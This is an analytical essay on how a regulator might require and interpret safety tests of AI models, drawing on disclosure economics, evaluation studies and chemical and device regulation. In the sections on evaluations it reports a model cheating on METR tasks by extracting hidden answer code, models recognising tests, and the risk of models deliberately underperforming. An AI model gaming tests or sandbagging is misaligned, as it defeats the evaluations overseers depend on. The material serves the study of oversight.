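Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender stayed silent, at least when the receivers didn't get repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Withholding was therefore a reasonable response to overly trusting receivers.

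Suppose all five developers in the first example know their risks, but outsiders always treat a silent developer's model as 15% risky. The developers at 20% and 25% then stay silent, and outsiders underestimate their risk by an average of 7.5 points. If outsiders later saw the true risks, they would learn to expect 22.5% from a silent developer, and the developer at 20% would start to disclose. But an AI regulator gets this feedback slowly, if at all, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years and the regulator may never learn what the developer's tests found.

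Experiments like this usually recruit students, who play for small sums. They are good evidence that unravelling can fail even when the senders clearly have the information, because people don't always reason as the theory predicts. But they are a poor guide to how often AI companies hide results, because a professional regulator is probably more suspicious than a student, and a company has lawyers, a reputation and far more money at stake. The experiment also gave the senders their information, so it can't show whether they would have looked for it.

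### Why rivals may tell a regulator less

Callander and Li (2024) argue in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that a regulator may learn less by asking several informed companies than by asking one. They consider an industry in which an incumbent sells the existing product and other firms want to replace it with a new one. The firms know how good every new product would be, but the regulator doesn't. The firm with the best product takes the whole market. Firms can tell the regulator whether to approve the innovation, but they can't prove anything.

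The new firms earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so whichever of them would win the market recommends approval even if the innovation would be harmful. The regulator learns nothing about the harm from this advice. The incumbent already has a profit to lose, so it recommends approval only if its new product would beat both the existing product and every rival's. The regulator can trust this recommendation, but the incumbent makes it less often as the number of rivals grows.

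In the table below, each firm has a 50% chance of developing something better than the existing product. The regulator is so worried about harm that only the incumbent's recommendation can persuade it.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

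A less worried regulator would approve by default once enough firms were competing, since the best of many products is likely to be good. But it would then approve harmful innovations whenever a new firm recommended approval, even though the incumbent would still warn it about them.

One of Callander and Li's remedies is to protect the incumbent from competition for a while, so that it can profit from the innovation before a better rival arrives. Suppose the incumbent earns 2 a year from its existing product and could earn 4 from a new one, and it values each year's profit at 90% of the same profit a year earlier. It would recommend approval only if it were promised at least seven years of protection, which is a very long time to restrict competition in return for one honest recommendation.

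The result also depends on an assumption about how firms lobby. With three or more firms, there is another equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth and the regulator ignores anyone who disagrees with the rest. Callander and Li set it aside because it requires firms to lobby on a rival's behalf when they have nothing to gain. This is reasonable, but a regulator that could get such firms to talk would learn much more. Several AI companies also earn money from existing models, so more than one may have something to lose from a harmful innovation. Callander and Li expect more firms to be credible in such a market, although each would still judge an innovation by how it affects that firm's own prospects.

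Callander and Li give AI as an example of an industry that fits their analysis, but they say the analysis doesn't apply where firms can give the regulator hard information about outcomes. A verified test result is hard information, at least about the dangers that tests can measure. Their analysis is therefore a good reason for a regulator to ask for test results instead of recommendations.

Competition can also reduce the disclosure of hard evidence if disclosure is costly. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, expect a cartel to disclose more than two competing firms. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (2019) finds that, under some conditions, costly disclosure leads each informed party to reveal less when it expects others to reveal more, so consulting more parties can leave the decision maker worse off. If concealing evidence is costly instead, each party reveals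 more when others do. A regulator that wants to learn from several developers should therefore make reports cheap to file and concealment expensive.

### Duties that leave no gain from not looking

A duty to report test results doesn't require anything of a developer that has none. Adding a duty to keep records, such as a log of every evaluation the developer starts, makes the reporting duty easier to enforce. It also lets a developer prove that it hasn't tested. In the example where half of developers have tested, the regulator could then treat untested models as 15% risky instead of 17%, and developers whose tests showed a risk of 20% or 25% could no longer pass as untested. But without a duty to test, keeping records gives developers more reason not to test, because it makes a bad result harder to hide.

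Only the duty to test removes what developers gain by not looking for dangers, and only for the dangers it covers. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, or to see how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance, but not for the toxicity of the smoke. Likewise, if a rule made AI developers test whether a model could help with pathogens, they could still choose not to check whether it could copy itself to other computers.

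For dangers that aren't on the list, the regulator can reduce what a developer loses by reporting one. In the example with a 5% chance of danger, a developer that reports a danger loses the entire 40. If it could instead fix the model and still earn at least 22, it would run the test even though it had to report the result. Alternatively, the regulator could charge developers for releasing untested models. A charge of 1.1 would be enough to make a developer that suspects a 5% risk run the test, but one that suspects a 10% risk would need a charge of 3.2, and the regulator can't see what developers suspect.

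*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) gives a reason to be careful with record-keeping. It compares tests that a decision maker can observe with tests that a company runs in secret and discloses selectively. Secrecy helps the company only if the decision maker is already inclined to keep the product on the market, since silence would otherwise lead to withdrawal. In that case, both sides do better with secret tests under some conditions, probably because a company is more willing to look for problems when it can keep the results to itself. But hiding a result could be disastrous when the danger is severe, so it seems better to encourage testing by being lenient with developers that report problems early.

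The regulator should also choose the test, because a developer could otherwise meet the duty with one that is unlikely to find anything. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who don't know the quality of their goods and choose both the test and what to disclose. They expect simple pass-or-fail tests to dominate such a market. They also find that a higher passing standard could produce better information and reduce spending on tests.

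If the regulator runs its own test, its choice of test affects what developers tell it. In Lichtig and Mass (2024), *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, an informed party sees which test the other side will use before deciding whether to disclose. A regulator that cared only about how informative its test was would use one without randomness. Once it takes disclosure into account, the best test includes some randomness, so the regulator may do better by accepting a less informative test to get the developer to disclose more.

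Finally, a duty to test needs a real penalty for not testing. If a developer could delay access until the deadline in the American AI Security Act passed, it would again earn nearly 40 without a test.

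## What AI safety evaluations detect, miss and cost

If a developer sends its model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, it could still comply with about 1% of such requests. A model with that failure rate would pass 300 independent trials about 5% of the time. In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With 300 trials, that limit allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million such requests.

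The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are ten requests worded 30 ways each, and the model treats all wordings of the same request alike, the limit is 26% instead of 1%.

The failure rate of a model is also different from the detection rate of a test. Evaluators would need models they already knew to be dangerous to measure a detection rate, and models they knew to be safe to measure a false alarm rate. Charnock and colleagues discuss both kinds of error without giving rates, and the evaluations below don't give a detection rate for dangerous models as a class. Evaluators could train hidden abilities into some models and count how many a test finds, but that rate might not hold for abilities that weren't trained in deliberately. For now,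 a regulator has to work from evidence about particular sources of error, some of which are large.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many tests of biological risk consist of written questions for a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a test of whether models help people do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use.

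The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four people with AI models managed this (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

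Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial can't establish it.

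The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a regulator calls a model dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds, which here would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. With a 36% detection rate and an assumed 5% false alarm rate, a negative result lowers a 13% prior probability that the model is dangerous only to about 9%. If "dangerous" means tripling the odds, the same result lowers it to about 4%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need more than 300 people in each group.

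The trial also provides some evidence about false alarms in written tests. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, so a regulator relying on those scores might have flagged every model in the trial. Yet the models helped novices much less than expected from their scores. They often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A written test could therefore have a high false alarm rate for the danger of a novice succeeding in a laboratory, and a much lower rate for the same danger with a trained biologist.

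Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users may do better. The study also took too long to inform a decision about whether to release a model. The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, during which the researchers added two newly released models. The paper appeared six months after the last session. The American AI Security Act would allow at most 60 days, including an extension. A regulator could still use such trials to set its prior for later models.

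### Cyberattacks and changing versions

Tests of hacking ability are much faster because they need no human participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and directs models to attack them. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

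Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they leave its success rate very uncertain. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Suppose a regulator flags any model that completes the range at least once. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being flagged with ten attempts and an 83% chance with five, the number AISI gave some earlier models at the full budget. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of being flagged with ten attempts. But an attacker who made 60 attempts with this model on similar networks would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

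A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not complete, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also describes the version released in April to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, as much stronger than an early internal version. Some published comparisons had used that early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

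Even a perfect test can mislead a regulator if the developer later releases a different version of the model. Longer evaluations make this more likely. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during 20 business days of testing. A regulator could insist on testing the final version, but the developer would then have to finish the model and wait for the results before releasing it. Alternatively, the regulator could test an earlier version thoroughly and repeat a few of the most informative tests just before release.

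The ranges may also produce false alarms. They have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. If a model counts as dangerous only when it can attack well-defended networks, some models that complete the range will be safe.

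A different problem with older tests is that the best models pass nearly all of them. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A regulator that flagged any model able to do these tasks would catch the dangerous models, but would probably flag most other leading models too. The detection rate and false alarm rate would both be close to 100%, so the test would be worth nothing, however likely the regulator thought it was that a model was dangerous.

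### When a model cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

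The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

If a regulator had set its release threshold at 40 hours, the model would have passed under the standard method, which counts cheating as failure, and failed under the other two. The standard method can miss an ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success can exaggerate an ability, because real projects don't usually have an answer hidden in the files. Discarding attempts that involve cheating removes most of the evidence about several long tasks. A regulator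 should therefore choose the scoring method before it sees the results, and treat cheating as separate evidence of how the model tends to behave.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on information from the developer. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

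This measure has other sources of uncertainty besides cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A regulator that set a threshold anywhere in that range could easily have made the wrong decision.

### Under-elicitation

A test can also miss a danger because the evaluators didn't get the model to perform as well as it could, which is called under-elicitation. The evaluators may have used poor instructions, given the model too few tools or stopped it too soon. The model then fails a task that someone with more time or skill could get it to complete.

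AISI normally limits models on its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with this limit, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, but says that the limit understates what they can do. On the cyber ranges, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even that larger budget probably didn't reveal the full ability.

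Evaluators often have little control over these conditions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that its usage caps prevent large tests. Some now get days of access instead of weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its next words need fewer samples for an equally precise estimate.

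Falling prices make under-elicitation worse. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. An attempt that costs $900 today might cost between $1 and $100 in a year. If evaluators stop at a budget that seems generous at release, ordinary users may soon be able to use more computation on the same task than the evaluators did.

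*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a test. The first is that elicitation was adequate, and the second is that the evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm. The third is that the test is a valid proxy, meaning that a model that fails it can't do the dangerous task by some other route. The biology trial shows how the third assumption can be false. A model that fails a written test on assembling DNA might still help a novice who only needs to keep cells alive.

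Predicting the danger of future models requires seven assumptions:

- Evaluators have considered the ways in which the next models could cause harm.
- The tests are valid measures of the simpler abilities that serve as early warnings.
- Those simpler abilities must appear before the dangerous ones.
- Evaluators can draw out the simpler abilities fully.
- The gap between the simpler and the dangerous abilities, measured in computation, is large enough for someone to notice and stop.
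- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and design as well as computation.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

A regulator makes similar assumptions whenever it exempts a new model because its predecessor passed.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and to stop development if they can't justify them. They think the three assumptions about existing models may be justifiable for misuse by people, because evaluators can work with experts who understand what an attacker would try. They see no current way to justify full elicitation for a model acting by itself, since it could deliberately do badly on the test. Their proposal would therefore stop many models that no one had shown to be dangerous. Under the decision rule, stopping them is the best policy only if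 the prior is high or a dangerous release would be extremely harmful. Publishing the assumptions would be useful without the automatic stop, because a regulator could see which ones a clean result depends on.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 but did not report how often it occurred. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

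### How detection depends on testing effort

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to calculate how much testing is enough. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and gives the tests a sensitivity at each point, meaning the chance that they detect an ability the model has. It assumes that tests never detect an ability the model lacks. Evaluators then estimate the danger by the most severe ability that any test detects.

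Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model at level y has crossed a threshold at level T. It misses the crossing only if every test between T and y fails to detect anything. The probability of this is

exp(−A),

where A is the total sensitivity of the tests between T and y. The detection rate is therefore 1 − exp(−A).

For example, suppose the threshold is 5 and the model's level is 10. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, A is 2.5 and the regulator misses the crossing about 8% of the time. If the sensitivity is only 0.1 above level 6 because evaluators lack good tests there, A falls to 0.9 and the regulator misses the crossing about 41% of the time. With a threshold of 8, where only the poor tests apply, the regulator misses it about 82% of the time. Bova and colleagues report similar figures for their simulated scenarios. Quadrupling the sensitivity below level 6 would reduce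 the 41% to about 9% but would not change the 82%.

This suggests that a regulator should check whether tests exist just above its threshold, as well as at it. Testing only for the most severe abilities isn't enough either, because evaluators would have little warning before a model reached them. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near models' current estimated abilities and tests for more severe dangers.

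Extra testing has diminishing returns. Raising A from 1 to 2 increases the detection rate from 63% to 86%, and raising it from 2 to 4 increases it to 98%. The worked example of the decision rule assumes a prior of 13% and a loss of 900 from a dangerous release. With those values, the first increase is worth about 27 per model and the second about 14. Both are worth much more than the original test's cost of 5, so a regulator that can improve a poor test should often do so.

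However, the formula assumes that the tests are independent, and under-elicitation can make them all fail together. If there is a 20% chance that the evaluators' methods don't draw out the ability at all, the detection rate can't exceed 80%, however many tests they add. A second team with different methods would then be a better use of the money. Bova and colleagues also assume no false alarms, and their sensitivities are illustrative rather than measured.

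### Prices, staff and time

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* reports that running Cybench's hacking tasks cost about $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. Tests in which a model works through many steps cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars for a leading model. A similar test that includes images costs over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Neither test measures danger, but hacking tests also involve many steps.

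*Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, estimates that about 1,000 runs of each agent cost between $50 and $500. These figures are rough, since the listed prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5, more than twice the stated $500. Even if an agent completed all 1,000 runs without a safety failure, its failure rate on those tasks could still be as high as 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $15,000 at $500 per 1,000 runs.

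Evaluators can therefore afford to reduce chance error in short tests, but doing so in realistic ones costs far more. A single attempt at one of AISI's ranges can use 100 million tokens, about two-thirds as many as *Risky-Bench* uses for all 1,000 runs of an agent.

New tests can cost even more. Axios reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The flaws would also stop being useful for testing once they became public.

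Trials with people are expensive because they take up many hours of participants' time. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000. The larger trial needed to detect a doubling of the odds would cost about four times as much.

In a talk, Cottier gave a rough estimate that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. That is consistent with the price of the software flaws and the hours in the biology trial.

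Estimates of the cost of complying with regulation cover more than testing. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) calculates that the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, though it describes its assumptions as very conservative. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for a high-risk AI system would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. EU law classifies systems as high-risk mainly by how people use them, so this estimate is weak evidence of what it costs to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

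The number of staff needed is harder to estimate than the number of days. The EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate. Five evaluators working that long at $1,000 a day each would cost $100,000, and the developer's own staff might cost as much again. The staffing and cost figures are invented, but even if the true total were ten times higher, labour would cost only about $2 million.

Delay could be far more expensive. If a new model would benefit society by $1 billion a year beyond what existing models provide, waiting 20 business days would cost about $77 million. Testing can also cause harm outside the laboratory, as a breach during OpenAI's safety testing in July 2026 showed. The total cost of a test therefore depends mostly on delay and outside harm, which are the least certain parts of the estimate.

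### Which values are known and which are guesses

Only a few of the values the decision rule requires are known to within a factor of two. A regulator can usually calculate the price of running an existing automated test once it has chosen the model and the token budget. It can know how long an evaluation will last by setting the time limit. It can also calculate how often a test will miss, by chance alone, an ability that appears in a given share of attempts.

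The full cost c is a guess because it includes the delay. The detection rate d is a guess for nearly every danger that matters, even if evaluators can calculate it for a narrower ability. The false alarm rate f is a guess because it depends on how often models that succeed at a simulated attack would fail at a real one. A new model has no measured prior p, and the benefit B and loss L depend on forecasts of what people will do with it.

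Some of these guesses affect the decision more than others. The table shows variations on the earlier worked example, in which B is 100, L is 900, c is 5, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones.

| Change | Priors at which the test is worth requiring |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% to 31.5% |
| The test flags 30% of safe models | 4.7% to 26% |
| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 4.1% to 13.5% |
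| The test costs ten times as much | 8.2% to 14.8% |
| A dangerous release causes ten times the loss | 0.2% to 4.5% |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones | 9.0% to 10.7% |

At a prior of 10%, the test is worth requiring in every row except the one with the larger loss, where the regulator should refuse the model without testing it. At a prior of 3%, the test is worth requiring only in the first row and the one with the larger loss. With the error rates in the last row, a test that costs more than 9, which is less than a tenth of the benefit from a safe model, is not worth running at any prior. A one-month delay to a model with a useful life of one year would account for most of that 9.

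## Testing rules for chemicals, medical devices and drugs

Regulators of chemicals, medical devices and drugs don't know most of these values either, but they have decades of experience in deciding who must test. US law treats the three very differently. For most of the past 50 years, the regulator needed grounds for concern about a chemical before it could require testing. Makers of most new medical devices can avoid full approval by showing that the device resembles an older one. Drug companies must test every new drug before they sell it.

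The record shows which mistakes each rule tends to produce. It is weaker evidence of exactly what each rule caused, because drugs differ from industrial solvents in many ways besides the law.

### Evidence of risk before a test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers most industrial chemicals, and Section 4 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies test them. Before 2016, EPA had to issue a formal rule to require testing, and it first had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies produced it in large quantities and it could reach many people or much of the environment.

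The requirement to find a possible risk is circular, because EPA needed evidence of danger to justify the test that would provide it. EPA could avoid this problem by relying on production and exposure instead, but it then had to estimate how many people came into contact with the chemical, how, and for how long. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that EPA officials found this particularly difficult.

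EPA needed evidence that a chemical might be harmful before it could order tests for that harm, so its power to order tests depended on how much evidence the courts demanded. In the 1980s, it ordered tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that about 400 workers handled in making other products. Similar chemicals had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The manufacturers replied that workers wore gloves, and argued that EPA had to show an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), Chief Judge Patricia Wald rejected this argument. She wrote that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting such a risk, and could infer from how companies made and used the chemical that workers touched it.

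The decision rule supports the court's reading. The manufacturers' reading would have allowed tests only at priors above 50%, but at those priors the regulator in the earlier worked example should refuse the product without testing it.

EPA won, but the process took about four years. A federal committee recommended testing the chemical in May 1984, and the last results arrived in June 1988, even though the court had refused to suspend the rule during the lawsuit. An AI model could be obsolete long before such a process ended.

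By 1991, EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991). By 2005, it had required tests of 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its list, and GAO reports that each testing rule could take two to ten years to finish. EPA then required tests more often, adding another 34 chemicals between 2009 and early 2013. But GAO's later *Chemical Regulation* review found that a rule could still take three to five years, and the testing another two or more.

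Most of the 82,000 chemicals may have been too safe or too rare to justify a test, so these counts don't prove that EPA tested too little. Better evidence comes from the 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. In 1998, EPA found that only 7% of them had public data on all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour, and 43% had data on none. Companies later volunteered data on most of these chemicals, but not on about 300. A voluntary system can therefore produce data on most chemicals and still miss the companies with the most to hide.

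Companies had to give EPA 90 days' notice before producing a new chemical. Only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data, so EPA mostly predicted toxicity from chemicals with similar molecules. One study found these predictions very accurate for harm to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on algae growth. A regulator that judges a new AI model by its predecessor should likewise expect its predictions to be more accurate for some dangers than for others.

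GAO also found that when EPA asked for tests on a new chemical with an uncertain market, companies often dropped the chemical because they might never earn back the cost of testing. Requiring a test can therefore keep a product with small expected profits off the market. This matters more for a small company releasing a specialised model than for the largest AI developers.

### Why manufacturers did not look

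Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that the courts gave manufacturers a reason to avoid testing. Someone who sues over an illness usually has to prove that the product more likely than not caused it, which is hard if nobody has studied the product. A company that tests its chemical may supply the missing evidence against itself. Customers rarely reward it for testing, and competitors that sell the same chemical can use its results for free.

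A National Research Council study from 1984 fits this account. It found no toxicity information for about 80% of unregulated chemicals, compared with 38% of pesticide ingredients and 25% of drug ingredients, for which the law generally required tests. (A footnote in Wagner's article implies much better coverage of drugs and pesticides, which would make the gap larger.)

Manufacturers could also have skipped tests simply because they were expensive. By the mid-1990s, a full cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million. But companies could more easily afford to test the chemicals they made in large quantities, and they had tested those no more often than the others, which suggests that cost wasn't the only reason. The comparison with drugs is weaker evidence, since drug companies must study their products' effects on the body to sell them.

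AI developers are like drug companies in this respect. They measure coding ability because it attracts customers, and they learn something about hacking ability in the process. They also can't rely on a competitor's tests, since each model is different. Wagner's argument applies better to dangers that developers have no commercial reason to measure, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

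TSCA also required companies to report evidence of substantial risk immediately, but GAO notes that they generally did not have to submit results showing that a chemical was harmless. EPA officials wanted those results too, because they would have improved the agency's predictions. An AI regulator that collects only alarming results would have the same difficulty setting its priors.

### What changed in 2016

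Congress amended TSCA in 2016 so that EPA can order tests without writing a formal rule. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, the agency can now also order tests when it needs the results to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, which removes much of the circularity. Companies also can't start making a new chemical until EPA has made a decision on it, whereas before 2016 they could usually start after 90 days if EPA did nothing.

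EPA first used the new orders for Pigment Violet 29. JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* reports that the test results, together with data the manufacturer volunteered, led EPA to revise how it assessed exposure and health effects. EPA had found no unreasonable risk in its 2018 draft, but in its final 2021 evaluation it found unreasonable risk for most uses. This is one of the few cases where we can see that a required test helped change a regulator's conclusion.

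EPA ordered tests of nine more chemicals in January 2021 and later announced orders for eight of the next 20 chemicals it was evaluating (EPA, 2022). It sorts PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, into categories and selects members of each for testing. An AI regulator could do the same with families of similar models, provided it checked that the selected model was typical of its family.

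EPA's chemical reviews are still slow. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines since 2016, partly because of poor workforce planning. Marrapese, Watson and Amick are more favourable in *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*. They credit the amended law with nationwide bans on many uses of dangerous chemicals, but also want faster reviews and more resources.

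Companies can still fight an order in court. In July 2024, the D.C. Circuit (2024) cancelled an order to test the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane because EPA had relied on material outside the public record. The court sent the order back to EPA but did not decide that the test was unnecessary. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024) describes the decision as the first ruling on EPA's new power to order tests.

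An AI regulator could easily face the same problem, since its reasons for suspecting a model might come from classified intelligence or a developer's trade secrets. A law that allows the regulator to order tests should therefore specify how a court can review secret evidence.

### Europe's duty to supply data

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, requires companies to supply the data, on the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with information about its hazards, and at ten tonnes it must also submit a safety assessment. More information is due at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The regulator doesn't have to show that a substance may be dangerous before asking for any of this.

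Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH, over 100 times as many as the 185 that EPA had required companies to test by 2005. The comparison overstates REACH's advantage, because a registration can rely on old studies or on predictions from similar substances. But it still shows that a regulator can obtain much more information when it doesn't have to justify each request.

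The quality of the data has been much less impressive. In 2015, German government researchers published a screening of about 1,800 registrations for substances made in the largest quantities. More than half failed at least one requirement the researchers checked. The European Chemicals Agency's initial check covered only whether a registration was complete. The law required the agency to examine just 5% of registrations closely, a share the EU later raised to 20%.

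Occasional audits can deter false claims, but only if the penalty is large enough. A company with a deficient REACH registration has usually been able to keep selling while it supplies the missing data. If the only penalty is having to supply the data later, even a high audit rate gives companies little reason to supply it on time.

Tonnage is a convenient threshold for requiring tests because a company knows it before any testing. But it measures how much of a substance people might encounter, not how toxic the substance is. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the number of users, which would be a poor guide to the harm a single user could cause.

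### Devices that resemble older devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two main routes for medical devices. Full approval, for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The other route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof in both cases, but under 510(k) it can usually meet that burden without a clinical trial.

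Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, they report that 71% of the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) process and only 19% through full approval.

Those shares are weak evidence about which route is safer, because far more devices use 510(k). If 98 of every 100 reviewed devices used it and two received full approval, the same shares would mean that a fully approved device was about 13 times as likely as a 510(k) device to face a serious recall. Jonathan Dubin and colleagues (2021) compared recall rates for devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017, and found that fully approved devices were more than twice as likely to be recalled for any reason. This doesn't show that full approval makes devices more dangerous,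 because the FDA reserves it for products such as implanted defibrillators, which can kill a patient if they fail.

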